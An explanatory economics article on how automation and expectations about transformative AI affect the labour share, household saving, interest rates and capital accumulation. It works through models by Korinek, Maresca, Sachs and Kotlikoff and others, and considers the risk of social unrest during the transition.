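# Saving, investment and social unrest in the transition to a highly automated economy

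## What does automation change about saving and investment?

Automation is the use of machines or software to do work that people used to do. A society that wants more machines must use part of its output to build them instead of consuming all of it. In economics, saving is the income that people do not consume. Investment, or capital formation, is any addition to the capital stock, which consists of productive assets such as machines, buildings, software and data centres.

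For most of the past century, more than half of all income in the United States has gone to people for their work. That share tends to shrink as machines take over tasks, which might cause two problems during the transition to an economy that mostly does not depend on human work. Wages pay for some of the saving that finances new machines, so an economy with few wages might run short of funds for investment. Wages also give most people their stake in the existing order, so losing them might lead people to revolt.

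### Why saving equals investment

Take an economy with no foreign trade (a "closed" economy) and, for the moment, no government. In one year it produces goods and services worth 100, and households consume 80. The other 20 consists of things nobody consumed: new equipment, new buildings, goods still sitting in warehouses. National accountants count all of these as investment, so investment is 20. Production also creates income of exactly the same size, because whatever a buyer pays ends up with somebody as wages, rent, interest or profit. Income is therefore 100, households spent 80 of it, and saving is 20 as well. With Y for output and income, C for consumption, I for investment and S for saving:

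Y = C + I, and S = Y − C, so S = I.

Saving equals investment after the fact, whatever anyone intended. Suppose an economy produces 100, households spend 75 and firms order 20 of new equipment. The remaining 5 sits unsold in shops and counts as investment in stocks, so saving and investment both equal 25. Nobody planned that last 5, and firms will probably produce less the following year. The identity therefore does not show that more saving causes more investment, but it does mean that an economy with output of 100 cannot consume 80 and also build 30 of new machines. To build 30, it must consume less, produce more or borrow from abroad.

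Part of investment only replaces the value that existing capital loses. If the capital stock is 300 and loses 5% of its value each year, then 15 of an annual investment of 20 goes to replacement and the stock grows by 5. If it loses 10% a year, the same investment leaves the stock 10 smaller. The rate matters for AI because computing hardware loses value fast. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, cites a leading Nvidia chip that cost around $60,000 at the time, and expects the same computing power to cost significantly less within a few years.

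### Who saves, and why

Households are only one source of saving. Firms save when they keep profits instead of paying them out to shareholders. Governments save when they collect more in taxes than they spend on current needs, and they reduce the country's saving when they borrow to cover those needs. In an open economy, foreigners can add saving by lending or buying assets. For example, a country that invests 20 units might get 8 from households, 9 from firms' retained profits and 4 from abroad, while the government's deficit subtracts 1.

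Households save for several reasons, not all of which depend on having a job. Most people save for retirement, when they expect their wages to stop, and as a precaution against illness or a period without work. Some want to leave a bequest to their children. Others, especially among the very rich, keep accumulating far more than they or their heirs could spend, because wealth brings status or power over other people. Wage-earners save mostly for retirement and as a precaution, so their saving depends on having wages that could be interrupted and will eventually stop, while a large shareholder's saving may have little to do with work.

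### How automation moves income from labour to capital

Economists often picture production as a list of tasks, each done by a person or a machine. Automation moves a task from people to machines, and the payment for it moves to the machines' owners. Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* gives the example of a car factory. Forty years ago, scores of workers attached parts by hand. Now robots do most of the work, and more of the return from selling a car goes to the company's shareholders, who own the robots.

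Automation can reduce the labour share, the part of national income that people receive for their work, and still raise total wages if output grows enough. Suppose production consists of ten tasks, each earning a tenth of total income, and workers do six of them while machines do four. With output at 100, wages are 60 and capital income (the income from owning productive assets) is 40, so the labour share is 60%. If a machine takes over one of the workers' tasks, the labour share falls to 50%. Output also rises, because firms adopted the machine for being cheaper or better. Total wages stay at 60 if output rises to 120, but they fall to 55 if it reaches only 110 and rise to 65 if it reaches 130.

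New capital can replace workers, but it also makes the remaining ones more productive. A better-equipped hospital, for example, gets more done with each nurse. Korinek, summarising a model built with the economist Donghyun Suh, describes a race between two effects: automation tends to lower wages, while the accumulation of capital that complements the remaining human tasks raises them. If automation moves too fast relative to investment, wages can fall even if machines never take over every task.

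### The US labour share

The broadest official measure of labor's share of income is the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic income*, which divides employees' wages and benefits by all income from domestic production.

| Period | Employee compensation, % of gross domestic income |
|---|---|
| 1929 | 49.5 |
| 1970 (peak) | 58.4 |
| 1980 | 57.7 |
| 2000 | 56.6 |
| 2014 | 52.2 |
| 2020 | 54.6 |
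| 2025 | 50.9 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 49.6 |

The 2025 figure includes a revision that the Bureau of Economic Analysis published in September 2026. Earlier press accounts, including one from Axios, put the share at 51.4% in the third quarter of 2025, compared with 58% in 1980. The last row comes from International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), which cites Commerce Department data. If the share for all of 2026 is below half, it will be the first such year since the series began in 1929.

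The labour share has also fallen on a narrower measure. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) covers nonfarm business, which is about 76% of the economy and excludes government, nonprofit institutions and households. On this measure, the labour share was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. It was 66.2% at the end of 1960, according to *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026). The broader and narrower measures have different levels, so figures from the two should not be combined to show a trend.

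It is unclear how much of the decline is due to automation. Axios also lists the weakening of private-sector unions, globalisation and outsourcing, each of which gave employers more leverage over pay. On the broad measure, the share barely moved between 1980 and 2000. Of the roughly eight percentage points lost since 1980, five and a half had gone by 2014, long before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Chatbots and AI agents therefore cannot explain that earlier fall, though factory robots may explain some of it.

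The lower share has not meant lower pay so far. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that hourly compensation, after inflation, rose by 1.0% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while output per hour rose by 2.1%. Total income was growing quickly at the time. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports that real gross domestic income rose at an annual rate of 4.4% and that corporate profits rose by $206 billion from the previous quarter. In terms of the ten-task example, the United States has so far stayed on the favourable side of the break-even point.

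### Two problems of the transition

In the earlier example, wages are 60 and capital income is 40. Suppose that workers save a tenth of their wages (6) and that firms and their owners save 35% of capital income (14), which gives the 20 that the economy invests. Now suppose that displacement (the loss of a job or of earnings because a machine now does the work) shifts 10 from wages to capital income, with output unchanged for simplicity. Workers then save 5. If owners save 35% of their larger income, they save 17.5, and total saving rises to 22.5. If they consume all of the extra 10, total saving falls to 19. If the displaced workers also draw 3 from their bank accounts to pay the rent, it falls to 16, only 1 more than the economy needs to replace worn-out capital. Displacement always removes the saving that workers did out of their lost earnings, but whether total saving falls depends on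 what the people who now receive that income do with it.

The second problem is political. As Korinek points out, social insurance mostly revolves around work: people qualify for a pension after decades of employment, and in many countries they get health cover through their jobs. Work also gives many people a sense of purpose. People who lose their pay, insurance and purpose at once have less reason to defend the arrangements under which they lost them. Korinek writes that large economic displacements have often led to social unrest and to populist or authoritarian movements, and adds that concentrated control over AI could itself weaken democratic institutions. Korinek gives no particular cases to support the generalisation about displacement, and groups together unrest and political movements that should be considered separately. Unrest here means collective action outside normal politics,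 which includes riots, sabotage (such as the famous machine-breaking of the nineteenth century), disruptive strikes and revolt, but not voting for a populist party.

Addressing one problem can also worsen the other. Payments to displaced workers may prevent unrest, but if the money comes from profits that owners would have reinvested, the economy builds fewer machines. Leaving those profits with the owners protects investment only as long as unrest is avoided, since few people will finance a data centre that they expect a crowd or a new government to seize.

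### The transition and the end state

Much writing on advanced AI concerns the end state, an economy in which machines can do essentially all work. Korinek uses two formulas to compare this economy with the industrial one. In the industrial economy, output is Y = A F(K, L), where A is technology, K is capital and L is labour. Firms could build more capital but not more workers, so labour became the bottleneck and wages rose as output grew roughly 20-fold. In the fully automated economy, output is Y = A F(K, L + M), where M is artificial labour, meaning computing power and robots that do what people do and that firms can accumulate like any other capital. Labour is then no longer especially scarce, and its value declines as machines multiply.

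Korinek argues that comparative advantage does not protect wages. He agrees with some economists that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, which they take to mean that people will always find work. Horses still have a comparative advantage over people in some things, yet the combustion engine ruined their economic value. Some human jobs would probably survive in sport, religion and childcare, where customers want a person, but they might not account for a large share of income.

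Full automation could make society as a whole very rich. According to *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, a review of the theoretical literature, fully automating production, so that machines build more machines, would dramatically raise growth and lower the labour share. Wages could rise or fall, since they would be a shrinking share of a rapidly growing total, and the outcome depends on factors such as the importance of natural resources. Even if wages fell, giving displaced workers what Korinek calls "a small sliver" of the extra output could leave everyone better off.

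Compensating workers for lost wages takes a small share of output only once output has grown a lot. Suppose output grows from 100 to 1,000 while the labour share falls from 60% to 5%. Wages fall from 60 to 50, and making up the missing 10 takes 1% of output. Early in the transition, say machines have taken over one task in ten and output has risen only to 102. Wages are then 51, so workers have lost 9 and owners have gained 11. Full compensation is still possible, but it takes 9 of the owners' 11 just when the economy needs somebody to pay for the next round of machines. A promise of later abundance does not help much here, because both workers' consumption and new construction have to come out of current output.

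How long the difficult period lasts depends on the path automation takes. Korinek's summary of the model with Suh gives four scenarios, including the following three. In the "business as usual" scenario, some tasks always remain for people, output grows by about 2% a year, and wages keep pace. In the baseline scenario for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at every cognitive task), full automation takes 20 years. Growth eventually reaches 18% a year, fast enough to double output in a little over four years, but wages collapse before automation is complete. In the aggressive scenario, full automation takes five years and wages begin to collapse in the third year.

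All of these paths assume that AI advances and automation proceeds at a rate set outside the model, however far wages fall. They show what would happen to incomes if nothing interrupted the process, but not whether a society would tolerate it. The fourth path, a single large bout of automation after which some tasks stay with people, is the most instructive about the link between saving and unrest. Wages collapse early, then recover and start to grow again once the economy has accumulated enough capital to make labour scarce. If saving were short in the meantime, this investment would take longer, prolonging the slump in wages and the hardship that might lead to unrest.

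## Would people still save if they expected machines to do most of the work?

Displacement changes saving by changing who earns what, but expectations can change it sooner, while people still have their wages. On the podcast *Moonshots* in January 2026, Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, took the extreme view that saving for retirement would not matter. "Don't worry about squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years," he said (Fortune, 2026). He predicted that AI and robots would make goods so plentiful that everyone would have a "universal high income". According to Market Realist's *Elon Musk says people shouldn't save up for retirement*, Musk made this conditional on "any of the things that we've said" being true. Rogelberg (2026) reports that in June 2026 he was still predicting that money would stop being important.

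The claim predicts both that machines will produce a great deal and that everybody will receive a share of it. Only the second prediction would make a worker's own saving pointless. Someone who expects output to grow tenfold, but expects to own none of the machines and receive no payments from those who do, has more reason to save than before. In the transcript published by The Singju Post (2026), the host Peter Diamandis asks how to get universal high income instead of social unrest, and Musk predicts both. A listener who believed him might well want savings to get through the unrest.

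In a Bloomberg column replying to Musk, Allison Schrager argues that people save as a hedge against an uncertain future. If AI resembles railways or electricity, she writes, growth will be unspectacular (it averaged just under 2% a year between 1850 and 1929), and old people will still have to pay for care. If AI is far more powerful and, say, cures cancer, people will live longer and have more years of retirement to pay for. If it disappoints, share prices will fall and governments will have less revenue for pensions. She agrees with Musk only about the case in which AI kills everyone. None of her scenarios quite matches the one Musk described, in which machines do nearly everything and everyone has a high income, but her argument for saving as a hedge holds even if that future is the most likely one.

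### A two-period example

Take a person who lives for two periods, cares equally about both, and earns no interest on savings. The best plan is to consume the same amount in each period, since an extra dollar is worth more in a lean period than in a rich one. If income is Y₁ now and Y₂ later, consumption is (Y₁ + Y₂)/2 in each period, and saving now is

S = Y₁ − (Y₁ + Y₂)/2 = (Y₁ − Y₂)/2.

| Income now | Expected income later | Saving now |
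|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0 | 25,000 |
| 50,000 | 50,000 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 100,000 | −25,000 (borrowing) |

The workers in the first and last rows expect the same technology. The first expects to lose the job to a machine, with nobody to replace the lost income, and saves half of present income. The last believes Musk and goes into debt.

Most people are unsure which row they are in. Suppose someone thinks that later incomes of zero and 100,000 are equally likely. If they were certain to get the average, 50,000, they would not need to save. Under uncertainty, the best amount to save depends on how much they dislike being poor. With logarithmic utility, a common assumption under which doubling consumption is worth the same at any level, that amount is about 18,300. Even someone who is 90% confident of getting the 100,000 should save about 6,800, because they would otherwise have a 10% chance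 of having nothing to live on. But if the government credibly promised at least 20,000 in the bad case, that person would do better to borrow than to save.

### Saving near "bliss"

The Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey asked in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928) how much a whole society should save if it cares about later generations as much as about itself. Ramsey assumed that there is a highest attainable level of enjoyment, which he called "bliss". Leaving aside the effort of working, the rule he derived is

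S × u′(C) = B − u(C),

where S is saving, C is consumption, u(C) is the enjoyment people get from it, u′(C) is the extra enjoyment from one more unit, and B is bliss. The left side is what the society gives up today by saving. The right side is how far it still is from bliss.

For example, suppose that bliss comes at a consumption of 100 and that the value of an extra unit of consumption falls in a straight line to zero at that point. Under the rule, a society should then save half of the gap between its consumption and 100. If it consumes 60, it should save 20, which is a quarter of its income of 80. If it consumes 90, it should save 5 out of an income of 95. At 100, it should save nothing beyond what it needs to replace worn-out machines.

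Ramsey's rule therefore supports Musk's view that people can stop saving, but only in a society that already has all the machines it could use. It doesn't justify stopping 10 or 20 years earlier, before people have built most of them. The rule also treats society as a single family that shares the result, so it doesn't show what an individual worker should do if somebody else owns the machines.

### Expected growth and interest rates

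One person who expects to be rich can borrow, but a whole (closed) economy cannot, since every loan needs a lender. If most households want to consume more now, the real interest rate (the return on lending after subtracting inflation) has to rise until enough of them change their minds. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, apply this reasoning to AI. Their starting point is a formula that economists, confusingly, also call the Ramsey rule:

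r = ρ + g/σ.

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ measures how willing people are to move consumption from one year to another. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 1% a year gives an interest rate of 2%, which is not far from recent experience. Growth of 30% a year, which Chow and colleagues use as their benchmark for transformative AI, gives 31%. That figure depends heavily on σ, which they note economists usually put between 0.2 and 2. With σ at 2, growth of 30% gives an interest rate of 16%.

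Fear of extinction has a similar effect, because it makes people value the future less and so raises ρ. People who expect AI to bring rapid growth and people who fear it will cause extinction should therefore both want to save less. The link between growth and interest rates also appears in overlapping-generations models, where people work and save when young, live off their savings when old, and do not plan for later generations.

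Interest rates at this level would not stop all investment. A data centre returning 40% a year would still attract lenders, but a block of flats returning 5% would not. Expectations of rapid growth might therefore leave the rest of the economy short of capital before AI ran short.

Chow and colleagues describe several exceptions. If AI makes future consumption much more uncertain, people save more as a precaution, which pushes interest rates down. If σ is 1 and growth has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, this would lower the interest rate by 2 percentage points. Rates would stay the same if people cared only about their consumption relative to their neighbours', or if AI kept creating new goods that people badly wanted.

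Using yields on inflation-linked bonds and forecasts for 89 countries, Chow and colleagues find that higher expected growth goes with higher real interest rates. This supports the direction of the effect, but the data come from economies growing far more slowly than 30% a year. In an earlier online post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI is unlikely over that horizon or financial markets are badly underestimating it.

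### A contest for shares of AI labour

The Ramsey formula concerns average consumption, so it doesn't account for the worker in the first row of the table, who expects average consumption to soar and his own to collapse. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, also considers who will own the machines.

In Maresca's model, all households start with the same wealth and the same beliefs. Each year there is some chance that transformative AI arrives. When it does, productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year and AI takes over all human work, with the total amount of labour unchanged. Households then split the income from this AI labour. A parameter λ sets how much each household's share depends on its wealth on the day AI arrives. If λ is 0, all households get equal shares, and if λ is 1, shares are proportional to wealth.

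Suppose λ is 1, so that income from AI labour is proportional to wealth, and the average household will receive 50,000 a year from it. A household with 10% more wealth than average will receive 55,000, and one with no wealth will receive nothing. Saving therefore earns the ordinary return on capital plus a larger claim on AI labour if AI arrives, so each household saves more than it otherwise would. But because they all do the same, none increases its share, and the average household still receives 50,000. Maresca calls this a form of prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best choice leaves everyone worse off.

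The contest also pushes the interest rate on loans above the productive return on capital, though the two are normally equal. As households accumulate capital, its productive return falls. They accept the lower return because capital also gives them a claim on AI labour. Lending gives no such claim, so loans must pay a higher rate to compensate. Otherwise everyone would try to borrow to buy capital.

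Maresca calculates first-year interest rates under two forecasts of when AI will arrive. One is based on estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. The other is based on the forecasting platform Metaculus and puts more weight on the near future.

| Division of AI labour | One-year rate, Cotra | One-year rate, Metaculus | 30-year rate, Cotra | 30-year rate, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (λ = 0) | 3.05% | 3.07% | 7.21% | 5.66% |
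| Proportional to wealth (λ = 1) | 9.85% | 16.34% | 12.22% | 12.47% |
| Strongly favouring the rich (λ = 4) | 10.87% | 18.51% | 13.29% | 15.44% |

The effect on saving is even larger. Without the contest, households consume more than the economy produces for the first 5 to 12 years, running down their capital because they expect to be rich. With the contest, they start by saving about 80% of output. Maresca calls this figure extreme and expects real-world frictions to reduce it. Nobody could save 80% of an ordinary wage, and a worker with no savings might well give up on a contest that the rich are bound to win. Still, the same forecast about technology can push saving below zero or far above normal, depending on how people expect society to divide the proceeds.

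A high interest rate would therefore not be enough to tell whether people were saving a little or a lot. Rates rise in the analysis by Chow and colleagues because people do not want to save, but in Maresca's model they rise even though people save enormous amounts and capital for new machines is plentiful.

One objection to the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma is that real saving pays for data centres, chips and power stations. If all households save more, there may be more AI labour to divide, and it may arrive sooner. In the example, a general increase in saving might then leave everyone with 53,000 instead of 50,000. Maresca's model rules this out by assuming that the amount of AI labour and the probabilities of its arrival are fixed. The paper acknowledges both simplifications and suggests treating AI labour as something that investment can expand. Households would then still have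 a motive to compete for shares, but their saving would no longer be purely wasteful. It might even be useful if there were concern about a shortage of funds for machines.

### Pensions and the fear of war

Nobody has yet lived through the arrival of transformative AI, but governments have promised people future income before. A universal high income would work much like a public pension that starts before old age. If people save less when the state promises them a pension, they would probably also save less if it promised them a share of the machines' output.

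In *Social Security, Induced Retirement, and Aggregate Capital Accumulation* (1974), Martin Feldstein compared American consumer spending between 1929 and 1971 with the estimated value of the pensions people could expect, and concluded that Social Security reduced personal saving by 30% to 50%. Dean Leimer and Selig Lesnoy, economists at the Social Security Administration, later found a programming error in his pension estimates. When they corrected it, the evidence for a large effect disappeared. Feldstein defended his conclusion with new estimates, and the dispute went on for years. In 1998 the Congressional Budget Office reviewed the research and judged that each dollar of promised benefits reduces private wealth by between zero and 50 cents.

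A study of Danish savers by Raj Chetty and colleagues (2014) helps to explain why the effect is not larger. They estimated that about 85% of savers are passive, meaning that they do not cut their other saving to offset automatic contributions to their pension accounts. Such people are unlikely to change their saving much because of a billionaire's forecast. A law granting everyone an income would probably have a larger effect, though the Danish and American evidence suggests that even this would displace only part of private saving.

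The closest parallel to the fear that AI will end in catastrophe is the fear of nuclear war. Joel Slemrod's *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986) compared American saving after the Second World War with measures of the perceived threat, including the "Doomsday Clock" of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Saving was lower when the threat seemed greater. In 1990, Slemrod published a comparison of countries in which the private saving rate was about 4 percentage points lower for every 10-point increase in the share of people who thought a world war likely. This effect is suspiciously large, and the comparison covered few countries, which differed in many ways besides their fear of war.

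If the effect is real, it may also apply to owners who fear losing their data centres to unrest. But unlike people who expect to die in a nuclear war, these owners expect to be alive and to need money, so they may instead save in another form or another country.

### What bond prices suggest about AI

The theory of Chow and colleagues implies that long-term interest rates should rise if investors come to expect either abundance or extinction. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked for such movements around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They compared changes in US government bond yields around these dates with changes around randomly chosen dates in the same years.

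Long-term yields fell after the release. At some maturities the average decline exceeded 0.1 percentage points and lasted about six weeks. Yields on inflation-linked bonds also fell, so a change in expected inflation cannot fully explain the decline. After adjusting for the number of bonds tested, declines this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time in a window of 15 trading days on either side of the release. In a 30-day window the figure is 13%, too high to rule out chance.

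To separate good news about AI progress from bad, Andrews and Farboodi checked whether the Metaculus forecast date for general AI moved earlier or later around each release. It moved earlier for 17 releases and later for 13. Yields fell mainly around the first group, the opposite of what one would expect if faster progress led people to stop saving.

There are several possible explanations. On the simplest model, the average release lowered investors' forecast of consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered their estimate of the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or the end of scarcity, by about 0.1 percentage points. Investors may instead expect AI to send more income to wealthy households, who save more of it and put some of those savings into bonds. Or they may expect faster growth to improve the government's finances and make its bonds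 safer. Andrews and Farboodi say they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right.

Another candidate is the fear of displacement. In a newer paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), Maresca drops the assumption that all households are alike. In this version, the safe interest rate falls to near zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11% a year. In Andrews and Farboodi's explanation, good news about AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets such as shares, while the people whose demand sets the price of safe bonds expect to consume less. These bond buyers are in the first row of the two-period table, so they save. Maresca's two papers predict opposite movements in interest rates from the same technology because they assume different things about who gains from it.

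Björkegren, in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), finds that yields fall around releases of closed AI models but rise around releases of open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. This may be because investors expect open models to spread the gains more widely, but the two kinds of release may also differ in other ways.

None of these movements is large. Many estimates of the "natural" rate of interest, the rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed, have risen by about one percentage point in the United States since 2020. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) examined how rates moved around news of AI developments and found that such news does not explain the increase. Bond prices show no sign that people are giving up saving because they expect abundance, but they are only indirect evidence about households, because banks, pension funds and foreign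 governments hold much of the debt.

### What workers expect to do

The American personal saving rate fell from 6.2% of disposable income in early 2024 to 4.0% in early 2026, according to official figures cited in 24/7 Wall St.'s *The Allianz Study Found That 67% of Americans Worry Social Security Won't* (2026). The cause is not clear from these figures, and many things other than AI affect the saving rate.

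The most direct evidence on AI comes from questions that the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston added to a national survey of about 1,300 household heads in December 2024 and December 2025. According to the Boston Fed's *Worker survey* (2026), the share of workers who feared losing their own job to AI rose from 5% to just over 10% over that year. The share who expected to save a smaller part of their earnings over the next 12 months rose from 11% to 21%.

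*How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers' Expectations* (Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler, 2026) found that workers who feared losing their job to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely than other workers to expect a lower saving rate. This estimate accounts for income, age, recent saving and other differences. The two-period example predicts the opposite, since people who expect to earn less later should save more now. Workers who expected AI to make them more productive were less likely to plan a cut in saving, which also contradicts the example because they had more reason to expect higher pay.

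Both results make more sense if saving depends mainly on what people can spare. Of the workers who could no longer afford what they had bought a year earlier, 35% expected to save less, compared with 11% of those who still could. Trouble affording things raised the chance of planning to save less by 13 percentage points among workers with no fear of AI, and by nearly twice as much among those who feared for their jobs. Chapleau and colleagues suggest that the worried workers may already have been in financial difficulty, or have expected to be soon. That is quite different from Musk's reason for not saving, and it suggests that a household may stop saving when, according to the two-period example, it should save most.

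It is also unclear how readily people change their expectations about AI. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes an experiment from March 2024 in which researchers told randomly chosen groups that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. Those told 2026 were not significantly more alarmed than those told 2060. The Boston Fed's figures show that worry has grown since then, but there is still little direct evidence on saving. The Boston survey recorded workers' plans, not their actions, and no study seems to follow households' actual saving as their expectations about AI change.

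## Can falling wages leave an automating economy short of capital?

The Boston survey suggests that people save less when they have less to spare. If automation permanently lowered wages, the same could happen across a whole economy, leaving less saving to pay for the next generation of machines.

In a simple model economy, the young work and save 20% of their wages, while the old own all the capital and spend everything they have. Each period lasts about as long as a career. By its end, the capital has worn out or the old have sold it to pay for their retirement, so the next period's capital is whatever the young have saved.

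| | Output | Labour share | Wages | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 100 | 60% | 60 | 12 |
| After automation | 130 | 30% | 39 | 7.8 |
| Output needed to restore saving | 200 | 30% | 60 | 12 |

Automation has raised this economy's output by 30% but cut its saving by 35%. The income that workers lost has gone to the old, who consume it. Saving would not recover until output reached twice its original level, which is hard to achieve with a third less capital.

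### A windfall for the old

Sachs and Kotlikoff (2012), in *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery*, turned this argument into a model. The young have no skills. They earn an unskilled wage, spend half of it and invest the other half in machines and in their own training. When they are old, they live off the machines and the skills. Output is

Q = 10 N^0.6 H^0.4, with N = L + uM,

where L is unskilled labour, M is machines, H is skills and u is the productivity of a machine. (The paper gives both exponents as 0.5, but its results fit 0.6 and 0.4.) Machines and unskilled workers are perfect substitutes here, while skilled workers complement both. One day u unexpectedly rises from 1 to 10.

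| | Before | First period after | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage of the young | 5.10 | 2.53 | 2.03 |
| Machines | 1.13 | 1.13 | 0.57 |
| Skills | 1.42 | 1.42 | 0.44 |
| Output | 18.11 | 51.88 | 22.66 |

Output almost triples at first because the existing machines now do ten times as much. Their owners are old and spend the gain. The young have to compete with much better machines, so their wage halves and they can save only half as much. The next generation starts with fewer machines and less training, which lowers its wage further. The only generation that gains is the one that earned the old wage when young and the windfall when old.

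Output ends up 25% higher than it began, so "misery" is a strong word for the outcome. Consumption rises from 13.0 to 20.6 among the old and falls from 2.55 to 1.0 among the young. Sachs and Kotlikoff assume that people dislike consuming so unevenly over their lives, and on their measure later generations are about 20% worse off. Someone who cared only about total lifetime consumption would prefer the new economy. But saving still falls sharply, from 14% of output to 4.5%.

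If machines are imperfect substitutes for unskilled workers, wages may not fall at all. The answer depends on elasticities of substitution, which measure how readily firms can replace one input with another. Better machines lower the unskilled wage only if

ε₁ > ε₂/θ,

where ε₁ is the elasticity between machines and unskilled workers, ε₂ is the elasticity between their joint product and skilled workers, and θ is the share of output that goes to skilled workers. If ε₂ is 1 and θ is 40%, for example, ε₁ has to exceed 2.5.

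### "Robots Are Us"

Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues (2015), in *Robots Are Us*, extended the argument to software and found that national income can fall as well. Their model economy has two products. "Corn" stands for everything machines can make, and firms produce it with capital and code. "Prayers" stand for services only people can provide. Both high-tech and low-tech workers can provide these services, but only high-tech workers can write code. As before, everyone works when young and lives off savings when old.

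The stock of code follows

Aₜ = δAₜ₋₁ + zHₜ,

where Hₜ is now the number of coders, z is the amount of code each of them writes, and δ is the share of the previous period's code that still works. Suppose that coders write 10 units in every period. If no code lasts, the stock is always 10. If 70% of it lasts, the stock grows to 17, then 21.9, and eventually 33.3. Alternatively, the economy could maintain a stock of 15 with only 4.5 new units per period, and so with fewer than half as many coders.

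In the main simulation, δ jumps from 0 to 0.7. Coders' pay rises because new code will earn money for a long time. People leave services for coding, which makes services scarcer and raises pay there too. Wages rise by 7.6%, and national income peaks at 7.8% above its starting point. But old code accumulates and competes with new code. In the long run, the economy has about 50% more code and needs fewer than half as many coders to maintain it. The others return to services, and the price of services falls by 43%.

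Wages end up 24.8% lower in terms of what they can buy. Measured in corn they fall by 43%, which matters more for investment because capital is made of corn. The young also have something new to spend their savings on:

φIₜ = Kₜ₊₁ + pₜδAₜ.

Here Iₜ is the income of the young, φ is the share of it they save (the "saving propensity"), Kₜ₊₁ is the next period's capital, and the last term is the value of the code that will survive into that period. Say the young used to save 100, all of it in capital. With wages 43% lower, they save 57. They spend about 22 of this on the rights to existing code, leaving 35 for capital, 65% less than before.

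Corn output in this simulation is proportional to the square root of capital times code. With capital at 35% of its starting level and code at 150%, the economy makes 28% less corn, since √(0.35 × 1.5) is about 0.72. It produces 27% more services, but national income still falls 4.2%. The labour share falls from 75% to 57.5%. The first generation of young workers gains the equivalent of a 14.2% rise in consumption, while people born in the long run lose the equivalent of 16.5%.

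The 65% fall in capital that Benzell and colleagues report comes after six model periods of 30 to 40 years each, or roughly two centuries. The rise in the interest rate is smaller in annual terms. The rate per period rises by 110%, but with a 35-year period this is an increase from about 2.8% to 4.4% a year.

### More saving, or better substitutes for capital

Benzell and colleagues ran the same simulation with a saving propensity of 0.85 instead of 0.2.

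| Change from starting point | Saving propensity 0.2 | Saving propensity 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| National income, peak | +7.8% | +25.6% |
| National income, long run | −4.2% | +16.8% |
| Wages, long run | −24.8% | −2.2% |
| Capital, long run | −65% | −35.8% |
| Interest rate, long run | +110.2% | +78.0% |

When people save more, capital falls less and later generations are better off than if code had never improved. But it is hard to imagine workers saving 85% of their wages. The lower figure is more plausible than the official personal saving rate of 4% may suggest, because the official rate subtracts what retired people draw from their savings, whereas the parameter covers only what workers save for old age.

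Between these extremes, high-tech and low-tech workers fare differently. In a run with a saving propensity of 0.5, somewhat shorter-lived code, and low-tech workers who complement high-tech ones, national income ends 8% higher. Low-tech workers gain the equivalent of 19% of their consumption, while high-tech workers lose 1%. With a saving propensity of 0.1, low-tech workers gain 1% and high-tech workers lose 22%.

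Less capital also does little harm if code can replace it. In another run, Benzell and colleagues made code a close substitute for capital. Capital fell by 87%, more than in the main simulation, yet national income rose by 36% and both groups of workers gained more than 30%. The AI equivalent would be software that lets firms manage with fewer buildings, vehicles and machines. Software that needs ever more data centres and power stations is closer to the main simulation, in which code cannot easily replace capital.

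National income also depends on what people buy. In a variant with a saving propensity of 0.7, Benzell and colleagues assumed that households raise the share of their spending on corn from a half to three quarters when code improves. National income then ends up 30% lower. Higher demand for corn draws more people into coding, so more old code accumulates, while services, which provide most of the remaining work, become less valuable.

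These simulations assume that only one firm at a time can use a given piece of code. If an owner can license code to every firm at once, and new firms can enter freely, all workers are 11.5% better off in the long run. If code becomes free one period after it is written, high-tech workers lose 9.7% and low-tech workers gain 8.0%, because writing code pays less and there is less reason to do it. The benefit from private ownership depends on competition, since wages and capital can still fall if the number of firms is fixed.

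### Small advances and large ones

Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015), in *Robots: Curse or Blessing?*, asked whether better robots eventually undo the harm that slightly better robots cause. In their simplest model, a unit of saving invested in robots yields Θ units of output without any labour. Savers can instead buy ordinary machines for people to work with, and they do so only as long as those machines yield as much as robots. If a is the share of human-made output that goes to the machines' owners, the wage is

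w = (1 − a)(a/Θ)^(a/(1−a)).

With a equal to a third, doubling robots' productivity, Θ, lowers the wage by 29%, because savers move their money from workers' machines into robots. The young then save 29% less. Their savings earn twice as much, but later generations still lose if they save a smaller share of their wages than a/(1 − a), which here is one half. If they save 30%, the doubling harms them as much as a 13% cut in their consumption.

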